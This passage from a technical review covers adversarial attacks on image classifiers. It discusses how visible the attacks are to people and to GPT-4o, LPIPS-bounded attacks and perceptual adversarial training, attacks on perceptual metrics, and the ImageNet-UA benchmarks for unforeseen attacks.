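A full human study of one attack costs about $293. Fazlija and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images, could rate all 2,966 images for about $5. They gave it similar instructions and the same scale, and showed it one image at a time.

GPT-4o rated 95.8 per cent of real photographs positively. It rated between 88.7 and 94.7 per cent of the images from DiffAttack and the three colour attacks negatively, but only 61.4 per cent of ACA's images and 29.5 per cent of AdvPP's. AdvPP's images received an average rating of +0.50 from GPT-4o and −0.52 from people. GPT-4o can therefore identify attacks with obvious flaws, but its positive ratings are weak evidence that people would notice nothing wrong. Fazlija and colleagues call human evaluation "still essential" on their project page.

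The failure on AdvPP may come from poor sensitivity to small distortions. In *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest image changes that such models could detect, and found that GPT-4o and several others performed well below humans.

No one appears to have published ratings of the SCOOTER images by GPT-4o's successors, but studies from 2026 test newer models on related tasks. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 models with 1,667 adults on real and AI-generated faces. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 92.8 per cent balanced accuracy, which gives real and generated faces equal weight, compared with 88.5 per cent for people in their twenties. Claude Fable 5 caught every generated face but misclassified 22.7 per cent of the real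 ones. Over six runs with different labelled examples, the average model changed its answer at least once on about a quarter of the portraits, partly through random variation between runs.

Newer models do less well on edited photographs. *Mandela-Bench* (Bao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) altered famous images so that, in most cases, only a factual contradiction revealed the edit. GPT-5.6 detected 40.9 per cent of the altered images, or 61.0 per cent when the prompt asked it to check the people, objects and era against what it knew. Gemini 3.8 Flash detected 66.3 per cent, or 80.5 per cent with the more detailed prompt. That prompt also made both models wrongly reject more of the unaltered originals. Detecting these edits requires knowledge as well as visual perception, so a low score doesn't mean that a model would miss NCF's colour changes.

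A more accurate detector isn't necessarily a better substitute for a human viewer. *Seeing the Edit* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on photographs that an AI editor had changed according to a written instruction. Without further training, none reached 60 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. After training on that editor's output, detectors scored between 93 and 100, but mainly by detecting traces that the editor leaves across the whole image. They still flagged its output when the edit itself had been undone. Such a detector could reject an image in which no person would notice anything.

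*VETO* (2026) compared models with people on whether an edit had succeeded. A Gemini model's judgements matched the majority of five human raters on 87.0 per cent of 300 outputs, and a Qwen model's matched on 71.9 per cent of the outputs it could be scored on. This agreement does not show that a model detects the same flaws as a person.

### Automatic image-quality scores

Fazlija and colleagues also computed a version of FID that uses features from DINOv2, a newer image network, instead of Inception-v3. Its ranking of the attacks was almost the reverse of the ranking from the human results, with a rank correlation of −0.94. NCF, the most visible attack, had the best (lowest) score at 147, and AdvPP, the least visible, had the worst at 1,865.

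They take the reversal as a warning about such metrics, but the number of images probably explains much of it. They used every successful image from each attack, so NCF's score was computed from about 2,700 images and AdvPP's from 241. A sample of 241 images can't cover the variety of the full set, which inflates the distance. Ranking the six attacks by the number of images alone gives nearly the same order as the score. The result is still a good reason not to use FID to compare attacks with different success rates, whether or not the metric misjudges colour.

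Scores that compare each altered image with its original avoid that problem. Fazlija and colleagues tested 15 of them, including LPIPS and SSIM, against the human ratings of individual images. TOPIQ, a learned quality measure, did best overall. Its rank correlation with the ratings was 0.46 for SemanticAdv and 0.27 for DiffAttack, but below 0.14 for the other four attacks. LPIPS was not the best measure for any attack.

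Some of this weakness comes from noise in the human data. NCF's images had fewer than two ratings each on average and DiffAttack's just over two, so even a perfect metric could not have matched them closely. Too few ratings doesn't explain the result for AdvPP, where TOPIQ reached only 0.10 even though each image had about ten ratings. The scores also measure distance from an original that the participants never saw, so a wall repainted in a believable colour can be far from the original without giving a viewer any reason for suspicion.

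### Viewers who were looking for edits

Participants in this study probably noticed more than someone scrolling past a single picture would. The study's title on Prolific was "How good are you at detecting modified images?", and participants could join a leaderboard. The instructions showed examples of recolouring, noise and sharpened edges, and half of the images participants then rated were altered. Each person saw 50 images from the same attack, which gave them a chance to learn its typical flaws.

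However, the instructions can't be the whole explanation. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), viewers told to look for changes flagged only 42 per cent of the images from an attack with a pixel budget of 16.

A robust target network may also force an attack to make larger changes, which Fazlija and colleagues suggest is one reason the colour edits looked cruder than those in the original papers. In a small study by Shaar and colleagues, where the attacks targeted ordinary networks, people took more than half of DiffAttack's images for originals. The human experiments used only one target model, so they cannot show how much of each gap comes from the attack and how much from the network's robustness. The results also come from ImageNet photographs and fairly young raters, with a median age of 29.

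### Attackers who don't need to hide

The results undermine the claim that these attacks are imperceptible, at least against a robust model and an alert viewer, but they don't show that the attacks are harmless. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* separates attackers who must avoid suspicion from those who only have to preserve the content. Its example of the second kind is someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past an automatic copyright filter. The viewers want the stream to continue, so they will accept obvious cropping or a refilmed screen. The same paper found no compelling real case in which an attacker needed the altered input to be indistinguishable from the original.

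SCOOTER tests whether attacks avoid suspicion. The ranking of the six attacks could be very different if an attacker only has to preserve the content. NCF was the easiest to spot, but it fooled the robust network about eleven times as often as AdvPP. For an attacker who doesn't need to hide, NCF would be the better choice, provided that people still recognise the objects in its images.

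## Attacks limited by perceptual distance instead of pixel distance

The six attacks in the SCOOTER study had no pixel budget, and people noticed their changes. An attacker can also keep a budget but measure it with a perceptual distance. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) built two such attacks on LPIPS in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*. The attacker still changes pixels and submits an ordinary image, but the budget limits how much the image's activations in a network change.

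Ideally, the limit would admit every change that a person cannot see and no others. Nobody can compute that set, so LPIPS stands in for it. Laidlaw and colleagues leave out the fitted weights and take the square root, which makes the distance the straight-line length between two lists of activations, $\phi(x)$ and $\phi(\tilde x)$:

$$d(x,\tilde x)=\|\phi(x)-\phi(\tilde x)\|_2\le\epsilon$$

The activations can come from the classifier under attack (a self-bounded attack) or from a separate network (an externally bounded attack). The main tests used AlexNet, an older image classifier, because its distances matched human judgements best.

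### Two ways to stay within the limit

PGD's two operations, the step and the projection, are easy to compute under an Lp norm but not under LPIPS, because the images within a given LPIPS distance of the original image form an irregular region with no simple formula.

*Perceptual PGD* (PPGD) approximates both operations. A small pixel change $\delta$ moves the activations by about $J\delta$, where $J$ holds the derivatives of the activations with respect to the pixels. PPGD looks for the step that raises the loss most while keeping $\|J\delta\|_2$ below a chosen size. With $g$ for the gradient of the loss, that step points in the direction

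$$\delta\propto(J^\top J)^{-1}g$$

The inverse of $J^\top J$ gives more weight to pixel changes that barely affect the activations. Suppose an image had two pixels, the loss rose equally with both, and the activations were ten times as sensitive to the first pixel as to the second. If each pixel affects separate activations, $J^\top J$ is diagonal with entries 100 and 1, so the step changes the second pixel 100 times as much as the first. For a real network the matrix is too large to invert, so PPGD approximates the result with five rounds of the conjugate gradient method, which only requires multiplying the matrix by one vector at a time.

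If a step ends outside the limit, PPGD follows the gradient of the distance back until the image is inside, which usually takes two or three corrections. A cruder method searches the straight line between the original and the altered image. Following the gradient made the attack stronger against one robust network, leaving 28.7 per cent accuracy compared with 45.2 per cent for the line search.

The *Lagrangian Perceptual Attack* (LPA) turns the limit into a penalty and maximises

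$$M(\tilde x)-\lambda\max\big(0,\ d(x,\tilde x)-\epsilon\big)$$

Here $M$ is the score of the strongest wrong class minus the score of the correct one, so it is positive when the network is wrong. The penalty is zero inside the limit. LPA starts with $\lambda=0.01$ and runs a series of gradient steps. If the image is then too far from the original, LPA multiplies $\lambda$ by ten and continues, for five rounds in all. If the final image is still outside the limit, LPA applies the same projection as PPGD. The limit is therefore hard, unlike the soft pixel penalty of Shaar and colleagues.

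### How often people noticed the changes

Laidlaw and colleagues tested how visible attacks were to people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. Participants saw one image for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second and another image for a second, then said whether the two images were the same or different. One image was a photograph from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and the other was an attacked version of it. The study collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. When the two images were identical, participants answered "different" 4.1 per cent of the time.

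The study covered PPGD, LPA and five attacks with narrower limits: L-infinity, L2, a JPEG-based attack, StAdv (which shifts pixels to nearby positions) and ReColorAdv (which remaps colours). Each attack had a small, a medium and a large budget. The last three columns give the error rate of a network trained against the same attack.

| Attack | "Different", small | medium | large | Errors, small | medium | large |
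|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 7% | 11% | 39% | 30.4% | 44.3% | 55.7% |
| L2 | 8% | 12% | 51% | 40.6% | 59.0% | 88.5% |
| JPEG | 6% | 16% | 51% | 19.5% | 25.2% | 44.0% |
| StAdv | 8% | 17% | 37% | 28.1% | 34.7% | 55.4% |
| ReColorAdv | 14% | 42% | 75% | 14.8% | 30.8% | 71.1% |
| PPGD | 7% | 9% | 25% | 47.9% | 68.6% | 91.8% |
| LPA | 14% | 27% | 45% | 76.5% | 98.4% | 100.0% |

The attacks' budgets are in different units. The medium budget is 1,200 for L2 (on the scale of 0 to 255), 0.05 for StAdv and 0.5 for the LPIPS attacks. All seven attacks can be compared by plotting the network's error rate against the share of image pairs that people called "different". By that measure, L2 was the strongest of the five narrow attacks. At its medium budget, people saw a difference in 12 per cent of pairs and the network's error rate was 59.0 per cent. L-infinity and StAdv caused fewer errors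 than that even at their large budgets, when people noticed more than a third of the changes.

The comparison is flawed because each attack faced a different network and the error rates include mistakes made without any attack. The L2-trained network misclassified 24.7 per cent of clean images, compared with 18.3 per cent for the L-infinity-trained one. Among images that the network classified correctly before the attack, the medium L2 attack still succeeds most often, on about 46 per cent, compared with about 32 per cent for L-infinity, 23 for ReColorAdv, 15 for StAdv and 12 for JPEG.

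PPGD did better than L2 at lower visibility. LPA and PPGD differ little in strength at equal visibility. Small LPA changes caused a 76.5 per cent error rate at 14 per cent visibility, and interpolating linearly between PPGD's medium and large results gives about 76 per cent at the same visibility. LPA looks far stronger than PPGD when both have an LPIPS limit of 0.5, but people also noticed its changes three times as often.

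The average AlexNet LPIPS distance for each attack and size had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of "different" answers. This is good evidence that LPIPS can calibrate whole attacks against each other, but little evidence about how well it works on single images, for which it predicted the SCOOTER ratings poorly.

### Training against perceptual attacks

*Perceptual adversarial training* (PAT) trains a network on attacks limited by LPIPS distance. Running LPA in full for every batch would be slow, so PAT uses a single run that raises $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 and skips the final projection. Laidlaw and colleagues compared PAT with adversarial training on pixel attacks, using ResNet-50 for all networks. "All narrow" is the share of images a network classifies correctly under every narrow attack, including the JPEG attack for ImageNet-100. PPGD and LPA use AlexNet distances with a limit of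 0.5.

| Dataset | Training | Clean | L-infinity | L2 | StAdv | ReColorAdv | All narrow | PPGD | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| | L2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 53.5% | 4.0% | 6.3% | 0.3% |
| | PAT, self-bounded | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% | 71.0% | 21.9% | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| | PAT, AlexNet | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% | 26.6% | 9.8% |
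| ImageNet-100 | L-infinity | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| | L2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% | 22.0% | 0.5% |
| | PAT, self-bounded | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% | 29.2% | 2.4% |
| | PAT, AlexNet | 75.7% | 46.8% | 41.0% | 39.0% | 40.8% | 25.5% | 31.1% | 1.6% |

On CIFAR-10, the order of these four defences under the L-infinity attack is the reverse of their order under both PPGD and LPA. On ImageNet-100, the L-infinity network also drops from first under the L-infinity attack to last under the perceptual attacks, though the other three score nearly the same under the L-infinity attack. A leaderboard that reported only L-infinity results would therefore rank first the defence that is weakest against perceptual attacks.

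PAT used none of the narrow attacks in training, yet it kept 32.5 per cent accuracy on ImageNet-100 when each image was tested against all five, compared with 12.3 per cent for L2 training and 0.5 per cent for L-infinity training. Laidlaw and colleagues explain this by measuring how far each narrow attack moves an image. The attacks differ enormously in L2 or L-infinity distance, so a pixel limit large enough to cover them all would ruin the training. Their LPIPS distances are similar, so one moderate limit covers most of them.

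Part of the advantage on CIFAR-10, however, comes from a larger budget than stated, because the training attack has no projection and can overshoot its limit. When Laidlaw and colleagues enforced the limit of 0.5 in self-bounded PAT, accuracy under all narrow attacks fell from 21.9 to 5.8 per cent, barely above the 4.0 per cent of L2 training. Mean accuracy over the separate attacks held up much better, at 41.4 per cent.

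### Which network measures the distance

The same LPIPS limit allows different perturbations depending on which network supplies the activations. AlexNet distances tend to be about twice as large as ResNet-50 distances, so Laidlaw and colleagues set limits of 0.5 for AlexNet and 0.25 for ResNet-50 to make them comparable. With these limits, one PAT-trained ResNet-50 kept 53.8 per cent accuracy under LPA when its own activations defined the distance, and 2.4 per cent when AlexNet's did.

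The likely reason is that the classifier computes its answer from the activations that a self-bounded attack must leave nearly unchanged. An attack bounded by AlexNet's activations does not have to keep the ResNet's activations nearly unchanged. The ranking of the attacks also depends on which network is used to measure distance. With the default projection, PPGD was slightly stronger than LPA in the self-bounded test (49.7 per cent accuracy left), but much weaker in the AlexNet test.

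The two versions of PAT are equally sensitive to the training limit. On CIFAR-10, the AlexNet version leads under all narrow attacks when trained with a limit of 1.0, but with a limit of 0.7 it drops to 16.7 per cent and the self-bounded version leads.

### Attacks on the distance itself

A perceptual distance is computed by a neural network, and small changes can fool neural networks. In *E-LPIPS*, Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen (2019) attacked the LPIPS distance in two ways. First, they moved a photograph's pixels as close as possible to an unrelated target image while keeping the LPIPS distance from the original as small as that of a slightly noisy copy. The results looked very different from the original. Then they looked for faint changes that produced a large LPIPS distance. With activations from the VGG network, the altered image was about three times as far from its original as two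 different photographs are from each other on average.

The two failures distort a robustness test in opposite ways. If very different images can have a small LPIPS distance, the limit allows visible changes, perhaps including some that alter the correct label. If faint changes can have a large LPIPS distance, the limit excludes changes that a real attacker could use, and the network looks more robust than it is. The human study partly tests for the first problem, since people saw no difference in 73 per cent of LPA pairs at the limit of 0.5. It does not test for the second, because none of its attacks was designed to produce a faint change with a large distance.

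*Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (Ghildyal and Liu, 2023) measured how common the second problem is. Each test used a reference image and two distorted versions, one of which every human judge had picked as closer to the reference. PGD then changed each colour value in the closer image by at most about 4 on the 0–255 scale, until the metric ranked the other image as closer. The attack reversed the ranking in 78 per cent of the sets that AlexNet LPIPS had first ranked correctly, compared with 24 per cent for plain L2 distance. LPIPS was therefore easier to attack, even though it had matched human judgements more often beforehand (92.4 against 79.7 per cent). Closer agreement with people doesn't always make a metric easier to attack, since DISTS, another network-based metric, started at 91.3 per cent and was reversed on only 21 per cent.

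Kettunen and colleagues propose averaging LPIPS over many random shifts, flips, rescalings and colour changes, which makes both of their attacks much less effective. In *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) instead retrained the channel weights of LPIPS on attacked images. They then used the retrained distance, again with a limit of 0.5, to attack PAT networks on CIFAR-10. The AlexNet version's accuracy fell from 26.6 to 4.3 per cent under PPGD, and from 9.8 to 0.2 per cent under LPA.

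They take this as proof of a stronger attack, but the two limits may not be comparable. Retraining makes the distance less sensitive to small changes, so a limit of 0.5 on the new scale may allow larger ones, and no human study has matched the two scales. Their evidence that LPIPS is too sensitive has a similar weakness, because it relies on pixel changes of up to 0.05, or about 13 levels, which they call nearly imperceptible. In the study by Laidlaw and colleagues, people noticed 39 per cent of L-infinity changes of only 8 levels.

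### Later tests of the attacks and the defence

PPGD is a poor measure of worst-case robustness. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Optimization for Robustness Evaluation beyond ℓp Metrics*, attacked one PAT network on ImageNet-100 with a general-purpose solver, which handles the loss and the limit together and sets step sizes automatically. At the same LPIPS limit of 0.5, PPGD succeeded on 38.5 per cent of images, LPA on 97.0 per cent and the solver on all of them. The small differences under LPA in the table above are therefore between defences with almost no robustness left at that limit, and a smaller LPIPS limit would separate them better.

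*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested PAT and 15 other defences on CIFAR-10, using nine attack types at 20 sizes each. It scored each defence's accuracy as a percentage of the accuracy of a small network trained on the same attack. PAT came sixth on average score, and the top three defences had all been trained on attacks limited by pixel distance, two of them with extra images. PAT came second on worst score, behind another defence trained on LPIPS attacks, but the two scored only 3.0 and 3.3 respectively, and every defence did worse than random guessing against its worst attack. PAT's clear lead in the original comparison seems to have depended partly on which pixel-trained networks it was compared with.

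### A limit that depends on direction

LPIPS replaces the pixel norm with a learned distance. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) stays in pixel space but lets the permitted size of a change depend on the image and on the direction of the change. Its example is a photograph of a rose hip with four changes of equal L-infinity size, 240/255. Noise, motion blur and stronger colours each leave a recognisable rose hip, but the fourth change turns the picture into an image of another class. An L-infinity budget large enough for the first three also admits the fourth, so a network that labels every image within that budget a rose hip must get the fourth wrong.

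Their measure, *projected displacement*, takes training images of other classes and treats the direction from the photograph $x$ towards each such image $\tilde x$ as unsafe. The threat of a change $\delta$ is

$$d_{\mathrm{PD}}(x,\delta)=\max_{\tilde x}\ \frac{\max(\langle\delta,u\rangle,\,0)}{\tfrac12\|\tilde x-x\|_2},\qquad u=\frac{\tilde x-x}{\|\tilde x-x\|_2}$$

The numerator is the distance the change covers in an unsafe direction. A threat of 1 means that the change goes halfway to an image of another class. If that image is 100 units away, a change of length 50 straight towards it has a threat of 1. A change of the same length has a threat of 0.5 if it is at 60 degrees to that direction, and 0 if it is at a right angle. Muthukumar and colleagues use 50 images per class, which gives nearly 50,000 unsafe directions for each ImageNet photograph.

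The limit on each direction is a flat boundary, so the permitted region is convex. Shrinking a change far enough always brings it inside, which avoids the projection problem of LPIPS. In tests with 150 common image corruptions, projected displacement separated most of them from label-changing differences about as well as DreamSim, a newer perceptual distance fitted to human judgements. L-infinity distance could not separate them in this way. Projected displacement does not measure visibility, however, since heavy noise can have a low threat. It may also miss a small edit that changes the label, such as replacing a small object in a large scene, because such an edit covers little of the distance to any complete photograph.

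Muthukumar and colleagues re-ranked six ImageNet models from RobustBench under an L-infinity budget of 16/255, then did so again with an added limit on projected displacement. With the added limit, ConvNeXt-L stayed first, and its robust accuracy rose from 25 to 32 per cent. XCiT-L12 rose from 4 to 17 per cent and overtook ViT-S-ConvStem, which rose from 5 to 13 per cent. The order of the other models didn't change, apart from a tie for third place.

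The higher accuracies are weak evidence for Muthukumar and colleagues' view that the L-infinity attacks had been altering true labels, because robust accuracy can't fall when the attacker has fewer options. Their combined limit also applies the value 16/255 to projected displacement, so a change can go only about 3 per cent of the way to an image of another class. They ran AutoAttack under the L-infinity budget and then shrank its results to fit the combined limit, without searching again inside the smaller region. An attack designed for the combined limit would probably lower the accuracies, and XCiT-L12 might lose the place it gained.

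## Ranking defences against attacks they were not trained on

Laidlaw and colleagues tested perceptual training on five attacks not used in training. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019) introduced a larger test of this kind, ImageNet-UA. Developers may train a network however they like, except on the test attacks. Nearly all of these attacks distort an image with a short hand-written program and search over the program's settings, such as the brightness of each flake in artificial snow. The budget limits these settings, and the network under attack receives an ordinary image.

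Results from the benchmark's two main versions are not comparable. The earlier version has six test attacks and uses ImageNet-100. The October 2023 version uses the full ImageNet and has nineteen attacks, eighteen of which Kaufmann and colleagues count as new.

### Searching the code of a JPEG file

JPEG, the usual file format for photographs, is an encoder and decoder that engineers designed by hand. The JPEG attack searches for an adversarial image in its code:

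1. Convert the image to one brightness channel and two colour channels, and cut each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 values.
2. Apply the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the 64 values of a block as the strengths of 64 wave patterns, from completely flat to finely chequered.
3. Divide each strength by a fixed number and round the result. The rounded numbers are the image's code.
4. Take a PGD step on the code to raise the classifier's loss, keeping every entry within $\epsilon$ of its original value.
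5. Decode the changed code, run the classifier on the resulting image and repeat from step 4.

Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so the attack replaces it with a smooth approximation.

The budget is an L-infinity limit on the code, with no separate limit on the pixels. Because of the division in step 3, equal changes to the code do not make equal changes to the image. The JPEG standard's example table for brightness divides the flat pattern by 16 and the finest one by 99, so a one-unit change in the code alters the image about six times as much along the finest pattern as along the flat one. This is the same unequal stretching as in the two-dimensional example, but here the factors are published.

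The fog attack adjusts the numbers a graphics algorithm uses to draw fog over the image. The snow attack adjusts the intensity of individual snowflakes. Gabor covers the image with small striped patches and searches for the most harmful arrangement. Elastic warps the image by shifting its pixels by small amounts that vary smoothly across it. The earlier version's sixth test attack changes pixels directly under an L1 budget, which limits the total size of the changes.

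### A score that allows for difficulty

For a network $M$ and an attack $A$, the earlier version computes

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A,M)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\epsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\epsilon_k)}$$

Here $\mathrm{Acc}$ is the network's accuracy under the attack at size $\epsilon_k$, and $\mathrm{ATA}$ (adversarial training accuracy) is the best accuracy that training against the same attack achieves at that size. A score of 100 means that the network does as well overall as separate networks trained for each size.

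The score covers six attack sizes so that it doesn't depend on a single one. Dividing by the specialists' accuracy adjusts for some attacks being harder to resist than others. At the largest size, a specialist still classifies 64.7 per cent of images correctly under the fog attack but only 1.1 per cent under the JPEG attack. A network that averages 50 per cent accuracy over the six sizes of each attack would score 67 against fog and 84 against JPEG, because specialists are more accurate against fog.

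The *unforeseen score* is the average of the six attacks' scores. It puts the attacks on a common scale based on how difficult they are for a trained network, which may not match how visible their changes are to a person.

### When stronger training lowers the score

In the earlier version, a ResNet-50 trained on L-infinity attacks of size 16 (on the scale of 0 to 255) scored 89.1 against L-infinity attacks and 37.5 on the unforeseen average. A ResNet-50 trained on L2 attacks of size 2,400 scored 79.6 and 50.7. Without any defence, the unforeseen average was 14.0. The network trained on L-infinity attacks therefore ranks above the other on the L-infinity test but below it on the unforeseen average.

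Stronger L-infinity training raised both the L-infinity score and the score on unforeseen attacks up to size 4. From size 8 upwards, it kept raising the L-infinity score but lowered the unforeseen one, probably because the network was fitting the peculiarities of L-infinity changes. A developer who chose the training size by the L-infinity score alone would therefore choose one too large for the best protection against unforeseen attacks. The 13-point gap between the two networks also overstates the difference between the norms, since L-infinity training does better on unforeseen attacks at a more moderate size.

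Training on both norms together barely improved the unforeseen score. For each batch, the developer runs both attacks and trains on the images with the greater loss, which doubles the computation. The best unforeseen score was 50.9, at sizes 16 and 4,800, but clean accuracy was only 68.4 per cent. Halving both sizes gave a score of 50.8 and clean accuracy of 76.5 per cent.

Training on some combinations of attacks made a network weaker even against the attacks in the combination. A network trained only on large L1 attacks scored 87 against L1 and 59 against L-infinity. Adding L-infinity attacks to its training reduced these scores to 62 and 44.

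Defences without adversarial training also improved the unforeseen score. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of simple image distortions, raised an ordinary ResNet-50's unforeseen score from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved its clean accuracy. The model's L-infinity score rose only from 2.7 to 6.1, so an L-infinity leaderboard would show little difference.

### The 2023 attacks and their human check

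The 2023 version replaces this score with a simpler one, UA2, which is the plain average of a network's accuracy under eight attacks, each at one medium size. Four are JPEG, elastic, snow and Gabor. The others overlay rings like wood grain, shift the colour channels within horizontal bands ("glitch"), draw coloured polygons ("kaleidoscope") or make the image blocky ("pixel"). Fog is now among eleven extra attacks for tuning defences and for fuller tests.

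In all nineteen attacks, a differentiable function turns the image $x$ and some settings $\delta$ into an altered image $A(x,\delta)$, and PGD searches for harmful settings with $\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon$. None of the attacks needs a trained generative model, so decoder reconstruction errors cannot explain a failure, although they might in the latent attacks described earlier.

Kaufmann and colleagues checked whether the attacked images kept their labels. Four people labelled each image by multiple choice or marked it as too corrupted. The majority answer was correct for 95.4 per cent of clean images and 91.2 per cent of attacked ones. Glitch was the worst case, with 80.2 per cent correct and 16.0 per cent marked as corrupted. Many of the attacked images look obviously edited, but the benchmark only requires that people can still recognise what they show.

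### The 2023 ranking

The table gives results for ten ImageNet models. The L-infinity column shows accuracy under 50 steps of PGD at 4/255. Models listed with a norm were adversarially trained in that norm at the stated perturbation size. DINOv2 is a large transformer trained on photographs without labels.

| Model | Clean | L-infinity | UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 ViT-large | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% |
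| ViT-base, L-infinity 4/255 | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% |
| ConvNeXt-base, L-infinity 4/255 | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-huge | 86.3% | 0.0% | 17.7% |
| Swin-base | 85.3% | 0.0% | 15.2% |
| ResNet-50, L2 size 5 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| ResNet-50, L-infinity 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50 with CutMix | 78.6% | 0.5% | 6.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |

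Kaufmann and colleagues report that Lp robustness and UA2 are correlated among adversarially trained models, but do not give a correlation coefficient. The four adversarially trained models in the table are consistent with this. The two larger networks score higher than the two smaller ones on both measures, although within each pair the model with higher Lp robustness has lower UA2.

Across all ten models, the rank correlation is only 0.35. The models are not a random sample, since Kaufmann and colleagues chose several for their high scores. Still, three models with no measurable L-infinity robustness beat both adversarially trained ResNets on UA2. Model size helps explain this. In the ConvNeXt-V2 family, without any adversarial training, UA2 rises from 9.8 to 19.1 per cent as the network grows from 28.6 to 198 million parameters.

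Defences can also have very different strengths that the average does not show. DINOv2 keeps 46.2 per cent accuracy under kaleidoscope and 14.3 per cent under JPEG, while the adversarially trained ViT keeps 8.1 per cent under kaleidoscope and 52.6 per cent under JPEG. The ViT would rank first on a benchmark with more attacks like JPEG.

The same problem affects the comparison of norms. The L2-trained ResNet-50 leads the L-infinity-trained one by 3.9 points, which Kaufmann and colleagues take as a reason to recommend L2 training as a baseline. The whole lead comes from the JPEG attack, under which the L2 network keeps 39.7 per cent accuracy and the L-infinity network keeps 6.9 per cent. Averaged over the other seven attacks, the L-infinity network is slightly ahead, at 10.4 per cent against 10.2.

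One plausible explanation is that the cosine transform acts like a rotation, which preserves L2 length but not L-infinity length, so an L2-trained network may be better prepared for changes along wave patterns. However, the two larger L-infinity-trained networks keep 39.0 and 52.6 per cent under JPEG, so the norm cannot be the only cause.

The decline under strong L-infinity training does not reappear in the 2023 version. A ResNet-50's UA2 rises from 6.4 per cent when trained at 2/255 to 7.9 per cent at 4/255 and 10.0 per cent at 8/255. These experiments stop at 8/255, about where the decline began in the earlier version, so it is unclear whether it would return with stronger training.

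### The best defences in 2023

On CIFAR-10, several defences beat ordinary adversarial training. Meta Noise Generation, in which a second network learns what noise to add during training, reached 51.1 per cent, compared with 39.8 for its L-infinity baseline. Combining L-infinity training with PixMix, which blends training images with other patterns, raised UA2 from 41.4 to 47.4 per cent and clean accuracy from 84.3 to 87.1.

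On the original dataset, networks scored 45.8 per cent with L2 training and 41.5 per cent with L-infinity training. When networks were trained on 50 million images from a diffusion model, the scores were 51.2 and 51.5 per cent. The advantage of L2 training therefore depends on the data and the training budget as well as on the test attacks.

On ImageNet-100, perceptual adversarial training reached 26.2 per cent, against 25.0 for L2 training and 17.5 for L-infinity training. Adding a penalty on variation in the network's high-level features raised it to 29.5 per cent but lowered clean accuracy from 75.0 to 69.4.

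### Rankings that change with the search

Kaufmann and colleagues also ran their attacks with random settings instead of searching for harmful ones, keeping the perturbation spaces and sizes the same. Among six versions of ResNet-50, the two adversarially trained ones ranked lowest under random settings, with 43.2 and 40.6 per cent accuracy, but highest when the attacks searched. The two rankings have a correlation of −0.54. Accuracy under random distortions mostly measures how well a network copes with bad image quality. Adversarial training helps little with this and lowers accuracy on clean images.

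A stronger search can also reverse PGD's ranking of two models. On ImageNet-100 at an L-infinity budget of 8/255, PGD left DINOv2 ViT-large with 37.7 per cent accuracy and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with 15.7. Kaufmann and colleagues then used two attacks from AutoAttack, which adjust their own step sizes and target particular wrong classes. DINOv2 fell to 0.0 per cent and the ResNet to 13.6.

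The PGD results for DINOv2 already looked unreliable. On the full ImageNet, quadrupling the budget from 2/255 to 8/255 lowered its accuracy only from 16.7 to 14.4 per cent, a much smaller drop than a competent search should produce. DINOv2's first place on UA2 is open to the same doubt, because the eight test attacks also rely on PGD and Kaufmann and colleagues did not repeat them with a stronger search.

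Huang, Zhang and colleagues measured how common this problem is in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026). They trained a linear classifier on top of each of 42 frozen, pretrained image encoders. They then attacked the same 994 ImageNet-100 images under an L2 budget of 0.25, first with 10 steps of PGD and then with 200, using the same number of restarts. "Survival" is the share of correctly classified images on which the correct class still scores higher after the attack than the class that was originally its closest rival.

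Between 10 and 200 steps, the survival of one transformer, ViT-B/16, fell from 60.1 to 8.4 per cent, and in a further test with 500 steps it fell to 5.9 per cent. DINO ViT-S/16, another transformer, lost only 2.0 points between 10 and 200 steps. Seventeen of the 42 encoders lost at least 20 points. Survival after 10 steps did not predict the later loss (rank correlation −0.006).

Running every test for longer is expensive. In this study, the attacks took 2.15 GPU-hours with 10 steps and 41.03 with 200. Huang and colleagues therefore looked for a warning sign in the short test, based on the *margin*, the correct class's score minus its rival's. Their measure, drift, is

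$$\rho=\frac{D_{10}-D_1}{L}$$

where $D_{10}$ is the fall in the margin after the 10-step attack, $D_1$ is the fall after a single full-length step and $L$ is the fall that the gradient at the original image predicts. If the gradient predicts a fall of 2, one step achieves 1.5 and ten steps achieve 2.5, the drift is 0.5. A high value means that the attack gains a lot by changing direction along the way, so more steps are likely to gain more.

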